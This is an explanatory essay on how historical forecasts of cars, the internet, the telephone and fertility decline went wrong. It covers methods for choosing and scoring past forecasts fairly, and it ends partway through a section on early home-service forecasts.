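# Past forecasts of the internet, mobile phones and fertility decline, and what they teach AI forecasters

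## Reference classes and the ways a forecast can miss

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover when machines will be able to do particular kinds of work, how quickly people will adopt them, and how their use will affect jobs, schools and families. Many concern dates that are still years away, so nobody can score them yet. People who want to know how far to trust them look at how experts did with earlier changes, above all the internet, mobile phones and the worldwide fall in birth rates, all three of which the experts are usually said to have missed.

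Even if the story is true, it shouldn't change a forecast about AI much until the forecaster knows how the experts missed. Expecting a machine twenty years before it arrives and expecting that nobody will ever buy it are both mistakes, but they call for opposite corrections. These cases are also famous partly because people remember them as misses, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often experts go wrong.

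### Forecasts, base rates and the outside view

A forecast is a claim about the future that someone can later check, and its horizon is the time between the claim and the date it refers to. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives old examples of good and bad wording. A forecast from 1980, with a horizon of twenty years, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, a number that anyone can compare with the count. A forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use some time between 1972 and 1988. No one can say whether it came true without knowing how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable.

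In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a story that illustrates several other terms. In the 1970s he put together a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also thought this team was slightly below average, though his own guess a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

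Those other teams are a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to inform a forecast about it. The 40 per cent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in the reference class. Taking the outside view means forecasting from that record and not from the details of one's own project. The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from the chapters it had already written. Writers often use these terms interchangeably, as Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out, but a reference class is a set of cases, a base rate is a number, and the outside view is a way of reasoning.

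Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for whatever is special about the case. For a team a little below average, that meant a forecast slightly worse than a 40 per cent chance of failure and seven to ten years to finish. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it. Kahneman calls the close match between forecast and outcome a fluke and refuses to count it as evidence. He argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

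That condition was easy to meet for textbooks, since Fox knew of quite a few teams that had done the same job. AI forecasters have no such list of past cases, and they disagree about what would belong on it. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, for example, ranks an AI that could do nearly everything people can do above agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, which leaves very little to compare it with.

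A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about eighty of every hundred events they give an 80 per cent chance should happen. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. Muehlhauser found that people in long-range forecasting exercises seldom state probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is poorly calibrated if they were 90 per cent sure of each one, but well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure. Good calibration can also be easy to achieve, since anyone can do it by giving even odds on a long series of coin flips.

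### Timing, adoption and second-order effects

A forecast about a technology can miss in at least three ways:

- A **timing error** is a wrong date for when a technology or capability becomes available, or for when a social change begins.
- An **adoption error** is a wrong estimate of how many people use a technology, how fast they take it up, or what they use it for.
- The third kind of error concerns **second-order effects**, which are changes in behaviour, institutions or markets that follow from wide use of a technology and were not its purpose. A forecaster can overlook such an effect, or predict one that never comes.

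Professional technology forecasters have mostly worked on timing and adoption. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to include a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but not its effects on society.

The motor car is a convenient test because its outcome is old and nobody in the AI debate has a stake in it. In 1900 Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years the country's large cities would have more cars than they then had horses (quoted in the historian James Flink's *The Car Culture*). American cities of all sizes had between three and three and a half million horses at the time, according to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*. The whole United States had only 458,377 registered cars in 1910, and the total did not pass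 three million until 1916, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). Pope spoke only of large cities, so the exact size of his miss is uncertain, but he was almost certainly years early. He correctly predicted that the car would become a universal means of transport. His mistake was an adoption error rather than a timing error, because the car was already on sale and he misjudged how fast people would buy it.

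Other forecasters expected too few cars. A writer in the *Literary Digest* declared in 1899 that the horseless carriage would never "come into as common use as the bicycle". The country then had 4,000 cars and 10 million bicycles, according to True West magazine, so the remark fit the facts of the time. The number of cars passed 10 million in 1922. A contributor to *Lippincott's Magazine* doubted that the car would spread widely, since Americans were a horse-loving nation. Some experts around 1900 thus expected too many cars too soon, while others expected too few in the long run, so selective quotation can make the forecasters of that time look either too optimistic or too cautious.

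The novelist H. G. Wells made a timing error about motorways. *Anticipations* (Wells, 1902) described them well, as roads for motor traffic alone, with the two directions kept apart and bridges where routes crossed. But Wells thought the building might start within the decade, and he imagined an English reader of 1910 learning from a magazine that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of such roads. Germany opened its first autobahns in the 1930s, and the United States began its interstate system in 1956.

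Early forecasts of second-order effects were mixed. Many people foresaw the suburbs. Wells did so by reasoning that people will not travel much more than an hour each way to work, so a city's radius is roughly the distance they can cover in an hour. That distance is four miles on foot and thirty miles at thirty miles an hour. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the land within reach increases from about 50 square miles to more than 2,800. He therefore expected the great cities to spread out and thin. He admitted that he had earlier believed the reverse, because he had simply extended London's past growth and pictured the result in colossal tenements. The Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900* reprints a list that also had Americans moving to the suburbs, but it predicted too that city houses would all but vanish and that building in blocks would be illegal.

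Hardly anyone foresaw what car exhaust would do to the air. A writer in *Scientific American* in 1899 looked forward to clean, odourless streets where vehicles moved "swiftly and noiselessly". In 1908 the journalist Harold Bolce estimated that not banning the horse cost New York about $100 million a year, counting deaths from manure dust, hospitals, street cleaning and traffic jams. At first events seemed to prove them right, as the streets got cleaner and there were fewer flies. Smog came later, when there were far more cars. Flink adds that no one at the time imagined how much mass car ownership would cost in roads, fuel and insurance, or how many people it would kill.

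A forecast can make one of these errors without making the others. Wells was early on motor roads, right about suburbs and wrong about aircraft, so there is no single answer to whether he was a good forecaster. He misjudged the adoption of aircraft rather than their timing. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, he believed that a practical flying machine was coming, but he did not think it would ever be "a serious modification of transport and communication", since people are land animals and get airsick.

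The same questions apply to a forecast about AI. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Losses and gains*, the communications professor Klaus Bruhn Jensen predicts that by 2040 AI will have changed daily life about as much as the internet did between the 1990s and the 2020s. He could be wrong because the systems aren't good enough by then, because they are good enough but people use them less than he expects, or because nearly everyone uses them but daily life changes little. A past mistake by internet forecasters is relevant to one of these possible errors only if it was the same kind of mistake.

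### S-curves and Delphi surveys

Forecasters usually assume that adoption follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Car adoption in the United States fit this curve well in its first decades, according to Federal Highway Administration figures.

| Year | Registered cars | Growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | |
| 1910 | 458,377 | 57-fold |
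| 1920 | 8,131,522 | 18-fold |
| 1930 | 23,034,753 | 2.8-fold |
| 1940 | 27,465,826 | 1.2-fold |
| 1950 | 40,339,077 | 1.5-fold |
| 1960 | 61,671,390 | 1.5-fold |
| 1970 | 89,243,557 | 1.4-fold |

A common model of the S-curve is the logistic function:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of users at time $t$, and $K$ is the saturation level, where growth stops. The rate $r$ sets how steep the climb is, and $t_0$ is the date at which half of the eventual users have joined. Long before $t_0$, the formula is almost the same as $K e^{-rt_0} e^{rt}$, which is exponential growth, so a high $K$ with a late $t_0$ produces almost the same numbers as a low $K$ with an early $t_0$. A forecaster in 1910 could have measured the growth of car ownership perfectly and still not have known the level at which it would stop.

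Later data can mislead too. Because of the Depression and the war, the number of cars fell in the early 1930s and in 1945 was only a little above its 1930 level. An analyst could reasonably have concluded from those figures that saturation was under 30 million, but by 1970 the country had nearly four times as many cars as in 1930.

When forecasters have no curve to extend, they often ask experts. In a Delphi survey, the organisers send experts a questionnaire that asks for answers and reasons, then return an anonymous summary so that participants can revise what they said. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds end, and the median usually serves as the group's forecast. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the decades after the Second World War. Anonymity keeps one loud or eminent person from swaying the rest. A panel can still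 converge on the wrong date, and the National Research Council reports a concern that pushing for consensus suppresses useful dissent.

### Why birth rates stand beside two technologies

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate women of that age did in a given year. Statisticians compute it by adding up the births per woman at each age in that year. Suppose women in their twenties had 0.1 births each per year, women in their thirties had 0.06, and no one else had any. The rate would be 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.06, or 1.6. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate is also 1.6, a record low.

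Replacement level is the fertility rate at which a population replaces itself without migration. Where few children die, it is about 2.1 births per woman. It is above two because some girls do not live to have children and slightly more boys are born than girls. Where child mortality is higher, replacement takes more births. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it near 2.2 for the world and argue that humanity has probably just dropped below it, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports. The United Nations' central projection puts that drop about two decades away, so professionals still disagree widely on timing.

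Fertility decline is a social change rather than a technology, although contraception contributed to it. It is relevant here because much of what people want from AI forecasts concerns social change, and few social changes have such a long record of numerical predictions. The United Nations has had a Population Division since 1946. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN's *World Population Prospects* is in its 28th edition and has estimates for 237 countries and areas going back to 1950. Recent editions also give probabilities. *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

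The three kinds of error apply loosely to fertility forecasts. A timing error is a wrong date for when a country's decline begins. An adoption error is roughly a wrong estimate of how fast small families become normal, or of the rate at which fertility settles, which corresponds to a saturation level. Second-order effects include ageing workforces and emptying schools. Demographers have an advantage that AI forecasters lack, since governments have registered births for generations and most of the mothers of the next twenty years are already alive. If demographers still went badly wrong, that should worry anyone who predicts the social effects of AI from much thinner data more than demographers' success would reassure them.

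The cases may also overlap. Mikhail (2025), in *Expert blames phones as a driving factor for the declining birth rate*, reports the argument that people who spend less time together get less practice at courtship and so have fewer children. Brown (2026), in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Doesn't Hold Up*, replies that fertility began to fall centuries before the iPhone. World figures support Brown on the long decline. The fertility rate was almost 5 births per woman in 1950, according to Our World in Data figures in IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026), and fell to 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 by 2024, according to the United Nations (2024). About three-fifths of the fall therefore came before mobile phones were common. Phones could still have contributed to the rest. If they did, part of the fall in births is a second-order effect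 of the phone, and treating the internet, phone and fertility forecasts as three separate expert failures counts some of the same failure twice.

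## How to choose and score past forecasts

Because people remember the internet, mobile phones and falling birth rates as misses, those three cases alone cannot show how often experts go wrong. A fairer study has five steps, in this order:

1. Write down a sampling rule, which says which forecasts count, before looking at how anything turned out.
2. Collect every forecast that fits the rule, including the dull and correct ones, and read each in its original source.
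3. Split each forecast into its separate claims, since one sentence can contain a date, a number of users and a social effect.
4. Score each claim by the kind of error it makes: timing, adoption or second-order effects.
5. Compare the results with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line.

An analyst has to set the sampling rule before choosing forecasts, because someone who already knows the outcomes will tend to think of the forecasts that now look foolish or brilliant. The rule might cover every prediction about the telephone in two named newspapers between two dates. Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, worked from set publications, search terms and years. Another option is to use a complete list from the time. Open Philanthropy reports that Richard Albright did this when he rated 100 technology predictions from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn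 and Anthony Wiener.

### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they turned out, and it can mislead badly. Suppose experts forecast what share of households would own each of 100 new technologies twenty years later.

| What happened | Technologies | Average forecast | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most households bought it | 10 | 30% | 80% |
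| It found a small market | 30 | 25% | 10% |
| It disappeared | 60 | 20% | 0% |
| All technologies | 100 | 22.5% | 11% |

Over the whole set, ownership was only about half what the experts forecast, so they were too bold. A historian who studies only the ten famous successes finds that ownership was 2.7 times the forecast, and concludes that experts are too cautious. Multiplying the next forecast by 2.7 would then raise a typical 22.5 per cent to 60 per cent, when the average outcome is 11 per cent. The historian would also miss that the experts had some skill, since they forecast higher ownership for the technologies that went on to do well.

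The same thing happens to forecasters who have no bias. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 technologies a 10 per cent chance of success, and exactly ten succeed. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looks back at only the ten successes will find that the forecaster thought each would probably fail.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome $Y$ had a part $\mu$ that a forecaster could know and a random part $\varepsilon$ that nobody could:

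$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac{1}{3}), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac{2}{3})$$

Both parts follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the fractions are their variances, so luck accounts for two-thirds of the variation. The perfect forecast is $\mu$, the best guess anyone could make. A second forecaster, called the extremist, always adds 2.5 to $\mu$ for no good reason.

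| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are far worse overall but more accurate for the highest outcomes. Most of those outcomes came from a fairly high $\mu$ plus a lot of luck. When the outcome was 2, for example, the perfect forecast averaged 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averaged 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Someone who predicts a revolution from every new gadget has the same advantage in a study that includes only gadgets that caused one.

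Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened can have serious consequences. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, a case Lerch and colleagues mention. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. To know whether they were bad forecasters, we would also have to look at the times they gave no warning and no earthquake came.

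The remedy is to group cases by what people forecast and then look at the outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. A shop that examines only its best-selling items on a given day will find that most of its forecasts were too low, because many of those items had a lucky day. Items that sold nothing were all over-forecast, since expected sales are never below zero. Both patterns appear even if every forecast was as good as possible. If the shop instead takes all the items it expected to sell ten times and finds that they sold ten times on average, it can trust that forecast. For technology, one could similarly take everything that experts expected 30 per cent of households to own and check what share of households did own it.

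Selection can also change which of two rival forecasters looks better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when scored only on records that occurred. The AI models generally did better on measures that also counted false alarms, because they predicted records less often and so raised fewer false alarms, though they missed more records. These measures aren't perfectly neutral either, since one of them can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

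### When it is fair to study only successes

Whether an analyst can leave out the failures depends on the question. An analyst asking whether AI will transform daily life needs the whole set, because the answer depends on how often technologies with similar forecasts failed. The analyst can leave the failures out when asking what people will have misjudged if AI does transform daily life, since that question assumes success. The sixty imaginary technologies that disappeared provide no evidence about how families adapt to a device that 80 per cent of them own.

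The two questions are easy to confuse. The argument "Experts underestimated the internet, so they are probably underestimating AI" treats a finding about a success as evidence that AI will be one. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40 per cent chance of changing daily life as much as the internet did. A study of successes can reasonably change what the forecaster expects to happen if AI does have that effect, such as which uses will spread first, but it gives no reason to raise the 40 per cent.

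Even for the second question, the analyst should choose cases because the technology spread widely, not because it surprised people. Suppose experts foresaw the main social effects of four of the ten successes and missed those of the other six. The six make better stories, so they become the famous examples. A sample of only those six would suggest that experts always miss the main effects of a successful technology, when in fact they miss them 60 per cent of the time. The same objection applies to using the internet, mobile phones and fertility decline as the sample.

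One advantage of starting from outcomes is that it can reveal changes nobody predicted, which a collection of old predictions cannot. In *Asking the wrong questions*, Evans (2017) recalls that his grandfather predicted "half of our world" but, as a father in the 1950s, could not imagine why his daughter wanted to work. An analyst can find such gaps by listing what changed after a technology spread and then searching for any forecast of each change. The resulting list of omissions cannot be used to estimate how often the forecasts people did make were wrong.

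### Anecdotes and the patent commissioner

Lists of famous bad predictions select on the outcome, since a prediction has to be wrong to be included. The main list of "clangers" in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* has 26 predictions. About fifteen underrate a technology, such as a 1926 dismissal of television as commercially impossible. About ten overrate one, such as a US Postmaster General's promise in 1959 that guided missiles would carry mail from New York to Australia before anyone reached the Moon. A reader could therefore cite the list as evidence that forecasters underrate new technology or that they overrate it. Nobody can compute an error rate from it, because the compilers had no reason to include predictions that came true. Caslon Analytics admits that the exercise is "somewhat unfair".

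Some of the quotations are also false. The best known is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", attributed to Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, in 1899. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced it after seeing it in a 1985 advertisement by the TRW Corporation. The company referred him to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) cited the other book, published in 1981, which gave no source.

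In his real report for 1899, Duell asked Congress to help improve the patent system and showed that the number of patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. In 1902 he said that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look "totally insignificant", according to Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*. Popik also found the famous line as a joke in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899. A study that relied on the quotation would record Duell as expecting invention to stop, when he expected it to speed up.

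An older version of the story concerns Henry Ellsworth, an earlier commissioner, who wrote in 1843 that progress seemed to herald "that period when human improvement must end". Sass points out that this was a rhetorical flourish about the rapid growth in patents, and that the same report named fields in which Ellsworth expected more of them. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports that many researchers have looked into the legend and none has found significant evidence for it. ANZ Bluenotes (2017) acknowledges that there is no evidence for the Duell quotation, but still uses it as its first example of a failed prediction from before 2016.

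Thomas Watson of IBM is similarly said to have forecast a world market for five computers. According to IBM, in an explanation reprinted by Caslon Analytics, people misunderstood something his son said at the company's 1953 annual meeting. IBM had taken the plans for a new machine to some 20 possible customers, hoping for five orders, and came home with 18. The real forecast was too low, but it was about one sales trip for one very expensive machine.

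Even when a quotation is genuine, it can be hard to establish what happened afterwards and why. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026), which takes examples from *The Experts Speak*, quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool: "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

### Pool's four types of statement

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Pool collected 186 predictions about the telephone, made over a 65-year period. This kind of study, which compares old predictions about a technology with what happened, is called a retrospective technology assessment. Pool sorted the predictions into four types, which Book and Frontani described when they applied his scheme to the internet. The examples below come from Elon University's summary of what people expected of the telephone and from American Heritage.

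| Type | Form of the statement | Example | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The telephone will be used in manner x | People will listen to concerts and news by telephone | Adoption |
| B | The telephone will be used in manner x, and society will change in manner y | People will use it to work from different places, and will move out of the cities | Adoption and second-order effects |
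| C | With wide use of the telephone, society will change in manner x | It will further democracy | Second-order effects |
| D | Anything else | Bell's patents are not worth $100,000 | Depends on the claim |

The types describe the form of a prediction rather than whether it came true, so they are a tool for the third step of the procedure. A Type B statement contains two claims that need separate scores, since people might have used telephones for work and still stayed in the cities. A Type C statement is conditional. If hardly anyone had bought a telephone, a prediction about the effects of wide use would have been neither right nor wrong, and a scorer should leave it out instead of counting it as a miss. None of the types covers timing, so the scorer has to record any predicted date separately.

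The prediction that people would listen to concerts by telephone shows why it matters to split a forecast into separate claims. In the late nineteenth century the novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people at home choosing by wire among the day's entertainments in every city on Earth. A telephone service in Hungary offered news, lectures and evening concerts from 1893 and gained more than six thousand subscribers, but radio later made listening by telephone obsolete. The prediction was right that people would want entertainment delivered to their homes but wrong about what they would use telephones for, which is an adoption error.

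Book and Frontani also report Pool's finding that the best predictions came from people who considered the market and the engineering together. Pool found too that visionary predictions about the telephone stopped once a significant number of American homes had one. An analyst who wants people's early expectations therefore has to collect them from the years before a technology is common.

### Measuring the size of an error

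For a claim about a quantity, such as a number of users, the simplest measure is the ratio of the actual figure $A$ to the forecast $F$. Its logarithm is better for averaging:

$$R = \frac{A}{F}, \qquad L = \log_{10} \frac{A}{F}$$

A ratio above 1, or a logarithm above 0, means the forecast was too low. IBM received 18 orders against a forecast of five, which gives a ratio of 3.6 and a logarithm of 0.56. A logarithm of 1 means the forecast was ten times too low, and a logarithm of −1 means it was ten times too high.

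The logarithm treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If one forecast is half the true figure and another is double it, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and wrongly suggest that the forecasts were too low overall. The logarithms of those ratios are about +0.3 and −0.3, which average zero.

For a claim about a date, the measure is the number of years by which the event came after the forecast date:

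$$D = t_{\text{actual}} - t_{\text{forecast}}$$

A positive number means the forecaster expected the event too early. If the forecast was a range of years, the scorer can count from its nearer end. Events that still have not happened are harder to score because the error grows every year. A scorer in 2026 can record a forecast for 1990 as at least 36 years early, but should not average that figure with finished cases as if it were final. Dropping such forecasts would be worse, because it would remove the most over-optimistic ones from the sample.

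The same forecasting error can often be measured either as a ratio or in years. US car registrations grew 57-fold between 1900 and 1910, or about 50 per cent a year, so a forecaster whose growth curve was two years early or late would have had the number of cars wrong by a factor of 2.2. In the 1960s, when growth was slow, the same two-year error would have put the number off by only 8 per cent. A large ratio for a fast-growing technology may therefore reflect a small error in timing, and a study that reports only one measure can make the same forecasters look hopeless or nearly right, depending on which it reports.

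Forecasts of second-order effects seldom include numbers, so the scorer can usually record only whether the change happened, whether it went in the predicted direction, and whether the technology plausibly had much to do with it. Two people should score each forecast independently, because the last judgment is often a matter of opinion.

### Two old forecasts, scored

Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that people would be looking up information in "a central data storage facility with wide access" by some date between 1971 and 1991. He points out that whether the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people, even though it sounds like a prediction of the internet.

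If the forecast means thousands of users, it was right, since the computer networks and online databases of the 1970s had that many. If it means millions, it was right just in time, because the internet reached a few million users around 1990. If it means a billion, it was wrong, because the internet didn't reach that number until about 2005, fourteen years after the end of the range. A strict scorer could reject all of these answers because the internet is not a central facility. Muehlhauser allows a vague forecast to count if all reasonable readings give the same verdict. Here they do not, so the right entry is "cannot be scored". The forecast should stay in the published total so that readers can see how much of the sample was too vague to use.

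His precise example is a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured an average of about 370 ppm that year. The ratio of actual to forecast is 0.97, but this overstates the forecast's accuracy because most of that carbon dioxide was already in the air in 1972. Greenpeace's *Limits to Growth 50 years later* gives the 1972 level as 325 ppm, so the forecast rise was 55 ppm and the actual rise was about 45, a ratio of 0.82. Readings reached 380 ppm around 2005, so the forecast was about five years early.

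To judge whether this forecast was skilful, we need a baseline that uses only what people knew in 1972. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa had been rising by nearly 0.9 ppm a year since 1959, and extending that trend in a straight line gives about 350 ppm in 2000. The meteorologist John Sawyer, whose foresight Common Dreams (2014) praises, quoted a rival expert estimate of about 400 ppm from his colleague Bert Bolin.

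| Method | Forecast for 2000 | Error in level | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since 1972 | 325 ppm | 45 too low | undefined | undefined |
| Straight line | 350 ppm | 20 too low | 1.80 | +0.26 |
| The 1972 forecast | 380 ppm | 10 too high | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| Bolin's estimate | 400 ppm | 30 too high | 0.60 | −0.22 |

The 1972 forecast beats the straight line on every measure, so the forecaster seems to have known something that the trend alone did not show, probably that emissions were accelerating. Bolin knew that too but allowed too much for it. His estimate is worse than the straight line in ppm and about level with it on the logarithm, which is a good reason to choose the measure before calculating the scores. It would take many more good forecasts to show that experts on the atmosphere usually beat a straight line.

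### What old long-range forecasts can still teach

Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts with horizons of ten years or longer, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Few such studies exist, and *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) calls assessments of long-term accuracy "almost non-existent". Muehlhauser also commissioned a new preregistered study from researchers whose earlier work he thought unusually transparent, but it ran into many of the same problems as the earlier studies.

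Vague wording and missing probabilities make past forecasts hard to score, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast was for 400 cities of more than a million people, but that count depends on where one draws a city's boundary.

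A raw success rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can build up a good record with easy forecasts, like predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Scorers could correct for difficulty with a baseline, such as a poll of educated non-experts from the same time, or a trend line like the one for carbon dioxide. Most old exercises have no such baseline, and Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess comparisons in the existing studies convincing.

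He also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. Where one method did better than another, it was rarely possible to tell whether the method was the cause, because nobody had assigned forecasters to methods at random. His last reason is that the old questions, and the forecasters' training, may be too different from today's for the results to apply now.

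These are strong objections to any single figure for how often long-range forecasts come true, and to claims that one forecasting method is better than another. They are much weaker against a precise forecast of something that governments or scientists have measured all along, such as population or carbon dioxide, because an analyst can still compute the error and can often build the missing baseline from old data. An analyst can also compare kinds of error within one collection. If the same people made claims about dates and about social effects, and far more of the claims about social effects failed, low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected both. But claims about social effects may simply be harder to get right. Muehlhauser's conclusion is about the evidence, so it remains an open question whether people can forecast well ten or twenty years ahead.

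Muehlhauser found the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work the most useful. Tetlock avoided most of these faults by planning the scoring in advance. He asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget, so he knew how well someone would do by guessing at random. When he published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance over that span, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from others' descriptions of the results. The questions concerned elections, economies and weapons, where the possible answers are clear from the start. Someone forecasting a new technology in its first years often has to guess what people will use it for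 before anyone can list the possible answers.

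## Forecasts of the internet

In 1995 Robert Lucky, a vice president of the telephone research company Bellcore, asked, "If we couldn't predict the Web, what good are we?" The computer engineer Gordon Bell quotes him in a talk printed in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*. Bell's explanation is that internet use had been growing exponentially, but the early part of the curve looked like a straight line. That may be why engineers underestimated the number of users. But other people had described most of what the Web would do more than twenty years before it existed, and some companies had lost a lot of money because they expected it too soon.

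### Two forecasts from 1968

*The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) is the most impressive early forecast of the internet. Licklider had run the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the US military, and Taylor was running it when they wrote the paper. About a thousand people were then using interactive shared computers at a few sites, and ARPA was planning to link 14 of these computers. Licklider and Taylor expected the links to grow into a "network of networks", whose users would form communities "not of common location, but of common interest". People would use the network to look things up in encyclopedias and catalogues, get tax advice and find out about events. They would seldom make a phone call or a business trip. Each person would also have a program that recorded who their friends were and what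 they bought, and handled minor matters for them.

The two men also worked out what this would cost. For each hour of use they allowed $1 for the terminal, $5 for a share of the processor, 70 cents for storage, $3 for the telephone line and $1 for software, or $10.70 in all, assuming people used their terminals 160 hours a month. At 40 hours a month, the terminal and storage would cost four times as much per hour, and the total would rise to about $16, or roughly $150 in today's money. But the price of processing had been halving every two years or less, so they expected the $5 for the processor to fall to about 63 cents within six years. They worried more about the telephone line, because its price was falling slowly and would soon be the largest part of the bill.

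In 1968, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor thought experimental networks would need at least two years, and that working systems might reach critical size in six "if everyone got onto the bandwagon". They were right about the experiments. The ARPANET, ARPA's experimental network, carried its first message in 1969 and linked about 15 sites by 1971. Six years was far too soon for the public, which did not join in large numbers until the 1990s, but the forecast assumed that everyone would take part, and not everyone did.

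Their social forecasts were less successful. They expected people to be happier online because they would choose their company by shared interests. They also wrote, perhaps as a joke, that unemployment would disappear because everyone would be busy debugging software. They did see that the network might widen the gap between people with and without access.

Taylor's office was funding the network, so the article was partly a plan that its authors could help carry out. The article is also famous because its forecast came true, so a fair test of the computer experts of 1968 would have to include the plans that failed.

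*Toward the Year 2018* is a better sample, because its editor chose the forecasters fifty years before anyone could know who was right. The Foreign Policy Association, an American educational organisation, published it in 1968, and Lepore (2019) reviewed it in *What 2018 Looked Like Fifty Years Ago*. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs expected people to send pictures and text, and to operate distant computers, almost as universally as they used the telephone. He was right, though the Picturephone, the video telephone he had in mind for the early 1970s, found hardly any buyers. He wrote that he "cannot guess" the effects on the world. Ithiel de Sola Pool, who later studied the telephone predictions, expected computers to hold people's tax, school, medical, bank and job records and to exchange them over a vast network. A researcher at a desk could pick out the purchases of people with low IQs and an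 unemployed relative. Pool asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but did not answer.

Lepore concludes that most of the machines people expected now exist, but that most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". But the record on technology was mixed. KNAU's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018) briefly lists two successes, pocket computers and long-distance video calls, and two failures, a universal language and control of the climate. The book's contributor on the atmosphere had put the chance that broad climate modification would succeed above 50 per cent. A demographer in the book expected 9.7 billion people in 2018, about two billion too many.

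Her judgment on consequences is a little unfair to the two men who wrote about networks. Pierce did not forecast the effects, so he could not have been wrong about them, and Pool identified the privacy problem decades before it affected most people. Her criticism better fits the IBM automation director Carlos DeCarlo, who was confident that American political institutions could absorb the new technology "without basic damage to its value systems".

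In an interview published by WSHU (2018), Lepore said she would ask humanists, women and activists for such forecasts instead of scientists and technologists. Her essay gives this view a little support, since it names Pool, a political scientist, as the book's most prescient contributor. But one good forecaster is weak evidence, and a comparison would need forecasts that historians and activists made in 1968.

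### Home services that came too early

In 1970 the engineer Paul Baran ran a Delphi survey on how people might use two-way communication at home. Baran had helped invent packet switching, the method the internet uses to send data in small separate blocks. The catalogue of the Institute for the Future (IFTF) lists his report, whose title covers demand from 1970 to 1990, under December 1971. Baran's *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) considers thirty services and estimates that the market would essentially start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year.

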